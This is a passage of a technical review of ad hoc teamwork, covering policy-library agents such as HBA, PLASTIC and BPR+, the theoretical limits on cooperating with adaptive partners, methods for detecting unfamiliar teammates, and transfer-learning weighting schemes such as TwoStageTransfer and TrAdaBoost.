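J(BR(τ), τ) − J(π, τ) = [J(BR(τ), τ) − J(π*, τ)] + [J(π*, τ) − J(π, τ)]

The first bracket is the loss from lacking a better response in the library, and the second is the loss from choosing the wrong entry. In the kitchen with two counters, the library had a response that worked, so the first bracket is zero and the whole loss comes from choosing the wrong entry.

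The loss can also be entirely in the first bracket. In the earlier soup example, an agent that did every job itself scored 120. Suppose that the agent's library contains only "carry only plates" and "carry only onions", and that the new partner stands still. Both stored policies score 0, so the agent loses all 120 points whichever one it picks and however accurately it has identified the partner.

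More experience can reduce the second bracket but not the first. A bandit, which selects policies based on their results, would eventually find the best stored policy for any unchanging teammate, but in this kitchen it would have only two policies to choose from, and neither ever scores. While the agent's belief still shifts between entries, the agent may string together parts of several policies and occasionally do better than any single one. Once the belief settles on one entry, the agent follows only that entry's policy, and its score levels off at or below that of the best entry.

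Blending agents such as AATEAM are slightly more flexible, because a weighted average of stored policies can produce an action sequence that no single policy would have chosen. But the average still draws only on those policies. If neither stored policy ever fetches both onions and plates, there is no reason to expect that mixing them will divide the work sensibly. A planner does better here, provided that one of its models allows for an idle partner. If all its models predict a partner who carries onions, it will wait beside the pot with a plate even when its partner is idle.

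### Teammates that react to the agent

Most teammates adjust their behaviour to what the agent does. Barrett and colleagues measured this reactivity by comparing, for each situation, the probabilities of the teammates' next moves after each of the agent's possible actions. A reactivity of 0 means the agent's action makes no difference, and 1 means different actions lead to completely different moves. The average was about 0.80 in pursuit on the 20-by-20 grid, 0.26 in two-attacker soccer and 0.51 in four-attacker soccer.

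A library can handle a teammate's reactions to the agent if its entries include them, for example through a model that takes the agent's latest action as an input. But a record shows only how the teammate behaved with the partner it had at the time. A chef who promptly hands plates to a quick partner may start fetching them himself when the partner is slow. If the agent now plays differently from the partner in the records, the old entry may stop fitting even though the teammate still follows the same rule.

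Teammates that react over a longer period cause a further problem, because the agent's past results can mislead it. *E-HBA* illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The players' interests partly conflict, but the point also applies to pure teamwork. The other player cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in all of the previous four rounds. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. An agent that alternates between cooperating for three rounds and defecting for three never sees the other player cooperate, so it records 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If it had kept cooperating, it would have earned 3 in every round from the fifth onwards.

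Knowing the other player's type isn't enough to solve this. As Albrecht and colleagues note, an agent that knew the rule but planned only three rounds ahead would still prefer to defect.

Early mistakes can also have lasting effects on a partner that learns. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht and colleagues ran HBA in 78 different two-player games with two actions each. They gave it ten types, always including the correct one, and varied only its initial belief. Some partners modelled HBA's behaviour over 10,000 rounds. HBA often identified its partner within three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. Even so, the initial belief significantly affected its long-term payoffs in many of the games, because it changed HBA's first few actions, and therefore what the partner learned about HBA and how the partner then played.

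HBA could undo the harm from its initial belief by planning far enough ahead, but the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of rounds planned. Planning further ahead, but not far enough, sometimes made the effect of the initial belief larger. Many of these games involved conflicts of interest, but the effect also appeared in games without them, and even a perfect library would not remove it.

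### What HBA can guarantee

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, worked out what a library can guarantee in principle. Their first result covers the favourable case. The teammate has one type throughout, that type is in the library, every entry starts with a probability above zero, and the agent uses ordinary Bayes' rule. They prove that its predictions then become correct. For any margin ε, however small, there is a time after which

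(1 − ε) · P_belief ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) · P_belief

P_true is the real probability that the game continues in a particular way, and P_belief is the probability that the agent assigns to that continuation. The result extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games in which the state does not change, by treating the environment as an extra player whose moves are the changes of state.

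The guarantee does not specify how long the agent has to wait. An agent can also predict its teammate correctly without knowing the teammate's type. Suppose a teammate cooperates until the agent defects, and then either forgives the agent or never cooperates again. The chance that it never cooperates again is 0.1 for the first type and 0.5 for the second. An agent that always cooperates will predict its teammate perfectly and never find out which type it has. If the agent defects once to find out and the teammate stops cooperating, the agent's belief in the second type rises from 50% to 83% and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on.

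For teammates that switch types, HBA has an alternative rule that adds up probabilities. This rule learns how often each type occurs if, in the long run, the types stop acting at random and stop choosing the same actions as one another. Otherwise, it can stay wrong indefinitely. For example, if a teammate always takes action A, and the library contains both that type and one that tosses a coin to choose between A and B, the belief in the correct type settles at two thirds rather than one. Another rule handles teammates whose types are linked, such as two players who never have the same type at the same time, but it needs more computation.

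The second part of the theory covers the case where every entry in the library may be wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare the ordinary HBA agent with an informed one that always knows its teammates' types. They consider only whether the agents finish the task and how long they take, and they give conditions under which the ordinary agent does as well as the informed one.

| What the agent with wrong entries achieves | What is sufficient for this |
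|---|---|
| It has some chance of finishing if the informed agent does | Every action it chooses could really lead to the end of the task |
| It is certain to finish if the informed agent is | It only enters situations that the informed agent might also enter |
| It finishes with the same probability | It only chooses actions that the informed agent might also choose |
| It finishes with the same probability within any time limit | The two agents' games match in their probabilities at every step |

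The third row applies in this simple form when the agent's only goal is to finish, however long it takes. The first three rows also require that the library cannot trap the agent. A trap is a set of situations that the agent never leaves, even though it keeps predicting that it will finish and some action would let it do so. The lone entry that starts with right instead of left creates such a trap.

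These conditions all concern what the agent does based on the entries' predictions, not how accurate those predictions are. This fits the examples above, in which a library of wrong types is good enough if it leads to the right actions. The matching condition in the last row is also practical because efficient software exists for checking it.

However, checking any of the conditions requires knowing the teammate's true type. A designer can check them in advance for teammates whose behaviour they can write down, but not for a stranger. The theory also covers only finishing the task, so it guarantees nothing about scores in a game like pursuit, where the predators start again after each capture. As a partial remedy, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest adding a library entry that learns the teammate's behaviour during play. If the entry eventually learns that behaviour correctly, the agent eventually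 escapes any trap. Their original HBA agent already had such an entry.

### An impossibility result for adaptive partners

No library or learning method can guarantee success with partners who adapt. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves this for a very simple setting, in which Alice and Bob play the same game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is the long-run average payoff she would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, minus the average she actually earned. The first average accounts for how Bob would have responded to that action.

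It is easy to make Alice fail if Bob never forgives a wrong move. One Bob coordinates with her as long as she plays action A, and another as long as she plays action B. If she plays anything else, he switches permanently to a safe action that earns her half as much. Alice cannot tell the two Bobs apart before her first move, so that move may permanently halve her earnings.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners. With such a partner, if Alice settles on one action for good, her long-run average payoff must be the same as if she had played it from the start, whatever happened before. The partner may still take a long time to adapt. For example, suppose Bob always plays the best response to the average of Alice's past actions, a standard learning method called fictitious play. If Alice has played her first action 1,000 times and now tries her second, Bob won't switch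 until she has played the second more than 1,000 times. If she tries it for only 500 rounds, she will earn nothing, and the action will look worthless even though it is good.

The proof relies on this delay. The game has N actions, and both players receive 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that Alice's method eventually settles on a single action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. He then picks the action she is least likely to have settled on and plays it whenever she has just played it. Otherwise he continues at random. With ten actions, Alice's average is at most about 0.2, although the action Bob picked would have earned her 1.

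Suppose instead that Alice never stops trying different actions. Bob knows her method, so he can work out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and matches her only if she stays longer, which she almost never does. She earns about 0.1 on average, although staying with any one of the ten actions would have earned her 1 in the long run.

A method could also decide at random whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions to cover this case, and show that for every learning method there is a forgiving Bob with whom

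regret ≥ ½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions the regret is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with more actions it approaches 0.5.

A bigger library does not solve this problem. Adding entries gives the agent a different learning method, and there is a different Bob with whom that method fails. In this strict sense, no library can cover all adaptive partners, or even all the forgiving ones.

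But the result is about the worst case. This Bob is an unusual teammate who knows exactly how Alice learns and uses that knowledge to keep her from finding out how to cooperate with him. The theorem does not show that agents fail with ordinary learners, and Alice could do well with the fictitious player if she were patient. When Alice decides at random whether to settle, there may also be no computer program that can carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could succeed with every forgiving partner that is itself a program.

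Loftin and Oliehoek conclude that researchers should make assumptions about why a partner adapts. One such assumption is that Bob adapts only if he expects to earn more than he would with a simpler, unchanging strategy. Another is that he reasons only a limited number of levels deep about Alice's reasoning about him. Either assumption might exclude the saboteur and keep plausible learners, although Loftin and Oliehoek did not develop a learning method that uses them. An agent with a library relies on a much narrower assumption, that the partner behaves like someone it has already met.

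### Unfamiliar teams in the pursuit task

In pursuit, a library-based agent still did well with unfamiliar teams. Barrett and colleagues gave PLASTIC-Model a library of four hand-written predator behaviours and placed it in the 29 teams from one of the student workshops, none of which was in the library. The agent's teams averaged 13.36 captures in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the agent copied the behaviour of the predator it had replaced. An agent that planned using the teammates' true behaviour did better still.

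The four models predicted these teams poorly, scoring 0.098 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Apparently a planner needs only a very rough idea of its teammates in this task. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that planning with incorrect models beat the student's own design.

The comparison favors the library, though. Many of the student predators were mediocre, and copying a mediocre predator is easy to beat, as the tests with greedy teammates had already shown. Some of the advantage must come from planning itself. A planner with one crude model and no belief to update might also have beaten copying, but Barrett and colleagues didn't include one in this test. The result therefore shows that the whole agent works with unfamiliar teams, but not how much the choice among the four entries contributed.

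The next experiment is more informative because it varied the library and kept the planner. The agent now used decision trees that it had learned from the student teams. In order of performance, from best to worst, the agents were:

- one that planned with the teammates' true behaviour;
- one that had a decision tree for the current team and knew which team it was;
- one that had trees for all 29 teams and had to work out which one it had joined;
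- one that had trees for the 28 other teams only;
- one that copied the predator it had replaced.

All the differences were statistically significant over 1,000 trials. The drop from 29 trees to 28 shows the effect of lacking the right entry when everything else is equal. The effect was small, which is consistent with the two libraries' similar prediction scores.

Students in the same class might have had similar ideas, so Barrett and colleagues also tested the agent with 12 teams from the previous year's workshop. These were the better teams of that year, chosen for catching the prey quickly on a small grid. With its 29 trees from the other class, the agent again did better than copying but worse than an agent given the teammates' true behaviour. Barrett and colleagues had found the same pattern with both sets of teams in their 2013 study. The two classes had the same teacher and much the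 same assignment, so the new teammates were still not very different from the stored ones.

Pursuit is also an easier task for an agent with unfamiliar teammates. Every competent predator heads for the prey, which rules out most of what a teammate might do. The agent makes a new plan at every step, so if it heads for the wrong side of the prey, it loses a few moves and can then correct itself. No single decision determines the result, whereas the choice of counter did in the kitchen. The student predators reacted to the agent's moves but did not learn from them, so its early mistakes did not change how they played later.

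How badly an agent does with an unfamiliar teammate therefore depends on whether its library contains a similar type and how similar that type is. *E-HBA* reports that when a library contains types similar to the true one, the predicted payoffs often become less accurate in proportion to the remaining difference, and the pursuit results fit this pattern. The effect of a given mismatch on the score depends on the task. Models that barely beat guessing were good enough to catch the prey in pursuit, but no soup was ever delivered in the kitchen with an entry that was right nine times out of ten.

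## Detecting an unfamiliar teammate and adding it to the library

Before an agent can deliberately transfer anything to a new teammate, it has to notice that the teammate is new. It can't tell this from its belief over the library, because it can assign 89% of that belief to an entry that predicts only half of what the teammate does. It therefore needs a separate test of how well the entry fits.

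### Measuring fit on an absolute scale

The simplest approach compares how well an entry predicts the current teammate with how well it predicted the teammate it came from. Suppose that an entry gave its own teammate's actions a probability of 0.8 on average, and that it gives the current teammate's actions 0.5 on average over 200 steps. Suppose also that these probabilities vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the steps are independent, the standard error of the average is

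0.3 / √200 ≈ 0.021

The gap of 0.3 is then about 14 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The agent could have flagged the teammate as unfamiliar much earlier, because the gap is already three standard errors after nine steps.

Real steps are not independent. A chef who takes an unusual route departs from the entry's predictions several times in a row, so 200 steps may contain only as much evidence as 20 independent ones. Even then, the gap would be more than four standard errors. The figure of 0.8 must also come from records that the agent did not use to build the entry, because a model predicts its training data better than it predicts new data.

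An unusually good fit to a library entry can also be a sign that a teammate is unfamiliar. For example, an entry might describe a teammate that goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. It gives that teammate's own actions an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but it gives the actions of a stranger that always goes left an average of 0.6. A test that flags only low averages would miss this stranger.

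In *E-HBA*, Albrecht and colleagues use a measure that they call confidence. At each step, the agent divides the probability of the observed action by the probability of the action that the entry considered most likely, and it averages these ratios over time. It then values each of its options as

(1 − C) · past payoff + C · predicted payoff

where C is the confidence. An agent with poorly fitting entries therefore relies mostly on what has actually worked. In repeated two-player games, this often improved results when the library contained the true type or a similar one, and otherwise did little harm. But the measure has a flaw, which Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge: an entry that considers all actions equally likely gets a confidence of 1 whatever the teammate does.

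### A hypothesis test for teammate models

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the teammate behaves exactly as a library entry specifies. The agent can generate artificial action sequences by drawing an action from the entry in each situation that has come up. If the null hypothesis is true, the teammate's real sequence should look like one of these.

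To compare sequences, the agent uses several scores z₁ to z_K, which measure how well a sequence agrees with the entry. One score is the confidence ratio from *E-HBA*. Another compares how often the teammate took each action with how often the entry predicted it. The test statistic is the average difference in score between the real sequence a and an artificial one â:

T(a, â) = (1/t) Σ_i (1/K) Σ_k [ z_k(a, first i steps) − z_k(â, first i steps) ]

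Here t is the number of steps so far, and i runs from 1 to t. To find which values of T are normal, the agent generates, say, 50 more artificial sequences, calculates T for each against â, and fits a bell-shaped curve that can lean to one side. It divides the curve's height at the real value of T by its peak height, and rejects the entry if the result is below 0.01. For a symmetrical curve, this rejects values more than about three standard deviations from the centre on either side, which would occur by chance about 0.24% of the time.

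Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on behaviours made of random probabilities, in 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each. The entry was correct in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the agent made the right decision at close to 100% of the steps, even when there were 20 possible actions. The frequency score did very badly by itself, because all random behaviours use every action about equally often in the long run. The test took less than 10 milliseconds per step.

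Detection worked less well for behaviours that react to the agent. The agent still usually accepted correct entries, but it detected wrong ones only some of the time because it watched the teammate without probing. If an entry is wrong only about how the teammate responds to an action the agent never takes, watching cannot reveal the error. The agent detected many more of the wrong entries when it acted at random, but testing a teammate this way hurts the team's performance.

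These figures count correct steps, which is a generous measure for an agent that starts learning at its first alarm. A single false alarm in 10,000 steps barely changes the accuracy but could still start a long, needless learning phase. The experiments also did not involve teamwork. The random behaviours had no rewards, and the reactive ones played the same 78 two-player games as HBA, in 57 of which the players wanted different outcomes.

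A test based on actions can also reject an entry with the right response, such as the one in the two-counter kitchen that got only the order of the ingredients wrong. This is a good reason to look at rewards as well.

### Recognising a situation by its rewards

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, proposed an agent that identifies a task from the results of its stored policies. Before it meets the new task, the agent runs every stored policy on every known task and records how the scores are distributed. It then plays one policy per episode and updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

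β_t(τ) ∝ P(u_t | τ, π_t) · β_{t−1}(τ)

β_t(τ) is the belief after episode t that the task is of type τ, and P(u_t | τ, π_t) is the probability that policy π_t would earn the observed score u_t on such a task. The agent can also use more detailed signals than the score, such as individual rewards or the full sequence of states.

In the soup game, suppose the agent thinks its teammate is equally likely to be an onion carrier or a plate carrier. The agent carries only plates, and the team scores 180. If the probability of that score is 0.3 with an onion carrier and 0.01 with a plate carrier, the probability that the teammate is an onion carrier rises from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.01) ≈ 97%. If the agent had done every job itself, the score would have been about 120 with either teammate, so it couldn't have used the score to tell which one it had.

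Rosman and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot golfer that cannot measure the distance to the hole. It has four clubs and has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. On a new hole at 179 yards, its first shot went 35 yards too far, and the robot could tell only that the error was between 20 and 50 yards. This fitted the 170-yard hole best, so it switched to the club for that hole. By the third shot it was certain that it was playing the 170-yard hole, and although this was wrong, the club it had chosen was the best one available.

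In a larger test, a base station sent a drone to one of 68 places in a wildlife reserve to look for poachers. Several versions of the method settled on an answer in about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every place. Two of the six versions had not settled after 50 episodes, so the speed depended heavily on the rule for choosing the next policy. Rosman and colleagues also found that a larger library and more episodes could partly substitute for each other, since either reduced the loss.

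These were tests with tasks and not with teammates. The method also shares PLASTIC's blind spot for strangers.

### Learning a stranger's behaviour and storing it

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) presents BPR+, which adds a test for new strategies. For each known strategy, the agent averages the probabilities of the most recent rewards under that strategy. If this average is below a threshold for every known strategy, the agent concludes that it is facing a new one. In the experiments, the threshold was 0.8 and the average covered seven rounds.

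The agent then explores, for example by acting at random, and counts how the other player responds in each situation. It turns these counts into a model, calculates the best policy against it, and adds both to the library. Finally, it simulates the old policies against the new model and the new policy against the old models, so that it can later recognise each strategy by the rewards it earns against it.

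Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with an opponent rather than a teammate. The agent knew two strategies, Tit-for-Tat, which copies the agent's previous move, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. In round 100 the opponent switched to Bully, an unfamiliar strategy that always defects. By about round 160, the agent had detected the change and learned the best response. When the opponent returned to Bully in round 300, the agent needed only about three rounds to find the right policy.

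The threshold of 0.8 works here because the same few payoffs keep recurring. In a noisy kitchen, even the correct entry might give any exact score a probability of 0.05, so the agent would constantly mistake a familiar teammate for a new one. A designer would have to tune the threshold for each task. The hypothesis test avoids this tuning by generating its own standard of comparison.

BPR+ also has to keep exploring after it has found a good policy. The best response to Bully is to defect. If the opponent then switches to Tit-for-Tat, it answers each defection with another, so the agent can't tell it from Bully and never discovers that cooperation is possible. When the opponent made this switch halfway through 100 rounds, the agent averaged 0.99 points per round without continued exploration and 1.67 with it. An agent that always knew the opponent's strategy averaged 2.0. With five other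 switches, exploring lowered the score by at most 0.05 points per round.

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, extended BPR+ to games with image input. They point out that rewards are especially uninformative in teamwork. If every mismatch between policy and partner earns zero, a score of zero rules out only the partner that the agent's current policy was meant for. The agent may have to try its policies one after another, and the partner may change again before the agent finds the right one.

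Their agent, Deep BPR+, therefore also learns a model of the partner's current behaviour and measures its distance D from each stored model. It multiplies the reward-based belief in each stored partner by a factor proportional to 1/D. If the rewards fit three stored partners equally well and their distances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the beliefs would be about 69%, 17% and 14%. This made recognition more accurate than in BPR+, particularly when the partner switched often.

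However, Deep BPR+ still detects strangers by rewards alone, which can fail in the situation that Zheng and colleagues describe. Suppose the library has ten partners, every mismatch earns zero, and none of the ten policies works with the stranger. Each failure contradicts only the entry for the partner that the policy suits, because the other nine entries also predicted zero. If the agent tries all ten policies in turn, every entry has predicted nine of the ten scores correctly, an average of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 would never detect the stranger. Comparing the partner's actions with the stored models on an absolute scale would help, and Deep BPR+ already calculates the distances this requires.

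The tests covered two cooperative grid games and one competitive soccer game, where rewards were somewhat more informative than in this extreme case. The other agent had five or six policies, two of them unknown to the learner. In one game, the first unknown policy appeared around episode 20 and the second around episode 175. Deep BPR+ detected and learned both, and recognised them when they reappeared. Across the three games it earned more reward than BPR+, partly because it started learning from a network trained on its old policies. Zheng and colleagues normally had the other agent switch policies every 5 to 20 episodes, but they stopped it from switching while the learner was learning a new policy. BPR+ relies on the same condition, as do two related methods, DriftER and MDP-CL, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). A real teammate might switch before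 the learner has finished.

### Teammates who switch behaviour midway

A familiar teammate can also become a poor match by changing from one known type to another, and an agent that has watched it for a long time is slow to notice. Suppose a teammate fully matches entry A and contradicts entry B for 200 steps, then does the reverse. With PLASTIC's update rule, B needs another 200 steps to catch up. BPR+ keeps every belief above a small minimum, which shortens this delay. With a minimum of 1%, B would catch up after 44 steps.

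In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), the experimenters replaced an agent's Overcooked partner partway through an episode with a held-out one that followed a different strategy. One version of the agent, TALENTS-Static, had become so biased towards the first partner that it failed to adjust to the second.

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a teammate switches behavior, so that the agent can discard evidence from before the switch. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, tested this on a task where two predators had to capture the same prey out of six stationary ones, and the teammate sometimes changed its target. Once a predator tried to capture a prey, it could not switch to another, so a wrong guess about the teammate's target could make the whole task fail.

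The ConvCPD detector builds a grid showing how probable each of the latest actions was under each known type, with one row per type and one column per step. When the teammate switches type, the high probabilities move from one row to another. A neural network of the kind used to recognise images learns to detect these changes and to identify the types before and after.

| Steps in the detector's window | Correct classifications |
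|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 14 | 53% |
| 10 | 22% |

With a 20-step window, the team finished faster than with an agent that ignored possible switches. With 14 or 10 steps it finished more slowly, and an older Bayesian detector did worst. These weaker detectors also slowed the team down when the teammate never switched, while the 20-step version did no measurable harm. However, the detector places the switch in the middle of the window, so the 20-step version reports it about ten steps late. Ravula and colleagues assumed that the agent knew every type, so ConvCPD can detect a switch between familiar behaviours but cannot identify an unfamiliar teammate.

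*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) keeps a running prediction error for each policy the other agent might be following. The error stays low for the correct policy and rises to a threshold for a wrong one. In principle, high errors for every policy could also reveal an unfamiliar agent, but the reported test used a predator that alternated between known policies every 100 steps.

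An agent can also react to a switch without identifying the new type. PACE, described in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), monitors its rewards for signs of a change, then clears its memory of the partner and explores again. It was tested in a version of Overcooked with limited vision, where its partners changed after five of ten episodes and it was not told when. PACE succeeded 43.5% of the time with the change, compared with 55.3% when the partners stayed the same. Two other agents succeeded about 12% of the time when partners changed.

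### The cost of false alarms and late alarms

If the agent mistakes a familiar teammate for a new one, it spends time relearning that teammate and adds a near-duplicate to the library. The team cooperates badly for longer when the agent is slow to recognize a new teammate. The agent can reduce both errors by collecting more evidence, but the team has to keep playing while it does.

The earlier example shows the trade-off. An entry averages 0.8 with its own teammate and 0.5 with a stranger, and the agent flags the teammate as a stranger if the average is below 0.65. Suppose that one teammate in twenty is a stranger, the steps are independent, and the agent decides once, after a fixed number of steps.

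| Steps before deciding | False alarms per 100 teammates | Strangers missed per 100 teammates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

After nine steps, the agent would detect nearly all of the five strangers, but most of its alarms would still be false. Waiting until step 25 means 16 more steps of poor play with each stranger, or 80 in total, but avoids almost six unnecessary learning phases. If each phase took 50 steps, waiting would be worth it. Waiting does no harm with familiar teammates because the agent is already playing the right response to them.

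This reverses if strangers are common or early mistakes are permanent, as with the predators that could not let go of their prey. Reacting slowly also lowers scores in ordinary Overcooked kitchens. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* varied how often an agent could choose a new policy from its library, from every step to every 400 steps. Across seven layouts, scores generally fell as the agent chose less often.

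Each unnecessary entry also makes the library more work to maintain. If BPR+ has n strategies with one policy for each, adding another strategy and its policy requires 2n + 1 new score distributions, which is 7 for a library of three and 201 for a library of a hundred. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) reduces the work needed for recognition by learning a model of how the situation changes from step to step in each task. A new task then needs only one new model, whatever the size of the library.

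A sensible rule would be to keep a new entry only if its policy earns noticeably more reward with the new teammate than the best stored policy does. This would leave out the chef who only fetches ingredients in a different order. But the agent has to learn the new policy before it can apply the rule, so the rule limits the size of the library without saving learning time.

Several recent agents still don't test whether a partner is unfamiliar. *ReCollab* (2025) watches its partner for the first 20 steps of a 400-step Overcooked episode, assigns it to one of the known types and plays the matching policy. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) updates its belief after every step but still selects the most likely of its known groups of partners. Both agents can work well if the new partner is close to a known type that calls for a similar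 response, but neither selection step detects a partner for whom no stored response is good enough.

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), the agent estimates its partner's abilities after each task and uses this estimate to plan later tasks with the same partner. This could reduce the need for new library entries, because a stranger may be a new combination of familiar abilities. Ten independent yes-or-no abilities, for example, can describe 1,024 different partners. But a description of abilities leaves out habits, such as which counter a chef puts the soup on, and these can differ between equally capable partners.

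## Reusing observations of past teammates to model a new one

Once an agent notices that its teammate is new, it needs a model of that teammate. BPR+ learns one from scratch, which may take more observations than the agent gets before it has to play. Barrett and colleagues compare the situation to pickup soccer, where someone who has played many games elsewhere watches a new one for a couple of minutes before joining in. That is too little time to learn how these particular people play, but experience from past games can fill some of the gaps.

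Their algorithm for this, TwoStageTransfer, appeared in the 2013 pursuit study. It trains one model on the agent's few observations of the new team together with its records of past teams. Some past teams resemble the new one more than others, so the algorithm gives each past team its own weight.

### Choosing the weights

Each step of pursuit provides four observations, one move by each predator, so watching a team for 100 steps provides 400.

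TwoStageTransfer evaluates a set of weights by using cross-validation to measure how well the resulting model predicts the new team. It splits the observations of the new team into several equal parts, trains a decision tree on the weighted records of past teams and all but one of these parts, and counts the tree's mistakes on the part it left out. It repeats this until it has left out each part once. It uses the past records only to train the trees, not to test them.

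The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Take each past team separately, as if it were the only source. Try ten weights for its records and note which one leads to the fewest mistakes.
2. Sort the past teams by these weights, highest first.
3. Go down the list. For each team, try the ten weights again, this time together with the records already added, and add the team's records at the best weight.
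4. Stop when the number of teams reaches a limit set by the designer. Train one decision tree on the new team's observations and all the records added.

The algorithm has to choose the weights again in the third step because past teams can behave alike. If two students wrote nearly identical predators, both teams may get a high weight in the first step. Once one team's records are in the mixture, the other's add little, and their best weight may be zero.

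If each of 28 past teams can have one of ten weights, there are 10²⁸ possible combinations. Trying a billion per second would take about 300 billion years. TwoStageTransfer needs 28 × 10 evaluations in the first step and at most 28 × 10 in the third, for a maximum of 560. But it may miss the best combination, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge.

The sorting is also fairly crude, because it ranks past teams by their best weight and ignores how many mistakes their records eliminate. A team whose records barely help, but help most at full weight, ranks above a team whose records eliminate a third of the mistakes at half weight. This matters if the designer's limit cuts the list short.

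The published pseudocode appears to contain a mistake. It selects the weight with the highest "err", which would be the worst weight if "err" means error. The algorithm that inspired TwoStageTransfer, described in *Boosting for Regression Transfer* (Pardoe and Stone, 2010), selects the weight with the lowest error. Barrett and colleagues presumably intended the same.

### How much a past observation counts

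The ten weights come from the formula

w_i = |T| / (|T| + |S|) × (1 − i / (m − 1))

|T| is the number of observations of the new team, |S| is the number of observations of the past team, and m is the number of weights to try, here 10. If i runs from 0 to 9, the second factor falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, so the last option is to leave the past team out. (The pseudocode runs i from 1 to 10, which would make the last weight negative. This is probably another slip.)

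In the main experiment, the agent had watched the new team for 100 steps and each past team for 50,000, so the largest weight is 100 / 50,100 ≈ 0.002. The paper's wording is unclear about whether this weight applies to each past observation or to a past team's entire record. If it applies to each observation, the record counts for about 50,000 × 0.002 = 100 steps, as much as the data on the new team. If it applies to the entire record, all 50,000 steps would count for less than a single new observation, and transfer would make almost no difference. The first reading is more plausible because transfer made a clear difference in the experiments.

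Under that reading, suppose that one branch of the decision tree covers a situation in which the agent has seen the new team four times. The predator went left every time. The record of one past team contains 2,000 cases of the same situation, and the predator went left in 500 of them.

If every observation counted equally, the tree would predict "left" with a probability of 504 / 2,004 ≈ 25%, and the new team's four moves would barely affect the prediction. With a weight of 0.002, the 2,000 past cases count as four and the 500 moves to the left among them count as one, so the prediction becomes (4 + 1) / (4 + 4) = 62.5%. If the agent had never seen the new team in this situation, the tree would predict 25% from the past cases alone, whatever their weight. The agent can therefore adapt its predictions to the new team where it has observed that team, and still make predictions where it hasn't.

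Data from past teams can still outweigh data from the new one. If all 28 past teams received the largest weight, their records would count for 2,800 steps against the new team's 100. Cross-validation is supposed to prevent this when it would make the predictions worse, but 400 observations are rather few for this. If a tree gets 40% of the moves wrong, the standard error of that figure is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) ≈ 2.4 percentage points, even if the moves are independent. Testing all the weights on the same observations removes some of the noise, but the algorithm picks the best results from hundreds of such tests, so some past teams will get a high weight by luck.

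### The boosting and bagging alternatives

Barrett and colleagues compared TwoStageTransfer with three existing transfer algorithms, all of which pool observations of past teammates without tracking which teammate each came from.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting for Transfer Learning*, introduced the first, TrAdaBoost. It is a form of boosting, which trains a series of models and changes the weights of the observations after each one. When the latest model gets a target observation wrong, TrAdaBoost raises that observation's weight, so that the next model concentrates on it. When the model gets a source observation wrong, TrAdaBoost lowers its weight, because the observation probably reflects different behaviour. It multiplies the weight by

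1 / (1 + √(2 ln n / N))

where n is the number of source observations and N is the number of rounds. With ten rounds and the 5.6 million past observations of the pursuit test, each mistake would cut the weight to about 36% of its previous value. The models from the second half of the rounds then vote on the final prediction.

Dai and colleagues' tests with text show why the weights matter. One task was to distinguish texts about cars from texts about aviation, with about 80 target texts and 8,000 source texts on different subtopics. A standard classifier had an error rate of 13.1% when trained on the target texts alone. Adding the source texts at equal weight raised this to 19.2%, which is negative transfer, while TrAdaBoost lowered it to 9.6%. In another task, TrAdaBoost did slightly worse than training without the source texts once there was more than one target text for every five source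 texts. Dai and colleagues also state that TrAdaBoost cannot handle several different sources at once.

Pardoe and Stone developed the second algorithm, TwoStageTrAdaBoost, after adapting TrAdaBoost to predict numbers instead of categories and finding two problems. When the source was much larger than the target, it took many rounds for the target data to gain influence, and by then most of the target data's weight could be on a few outliers. The weights of useful source observations also tended to fall to zero eventually. TwoStageTrAdaBoost lowers the source weights gradually, uses cross-validation to decide where to stop, and then freezes them while boosting continues on the target data.

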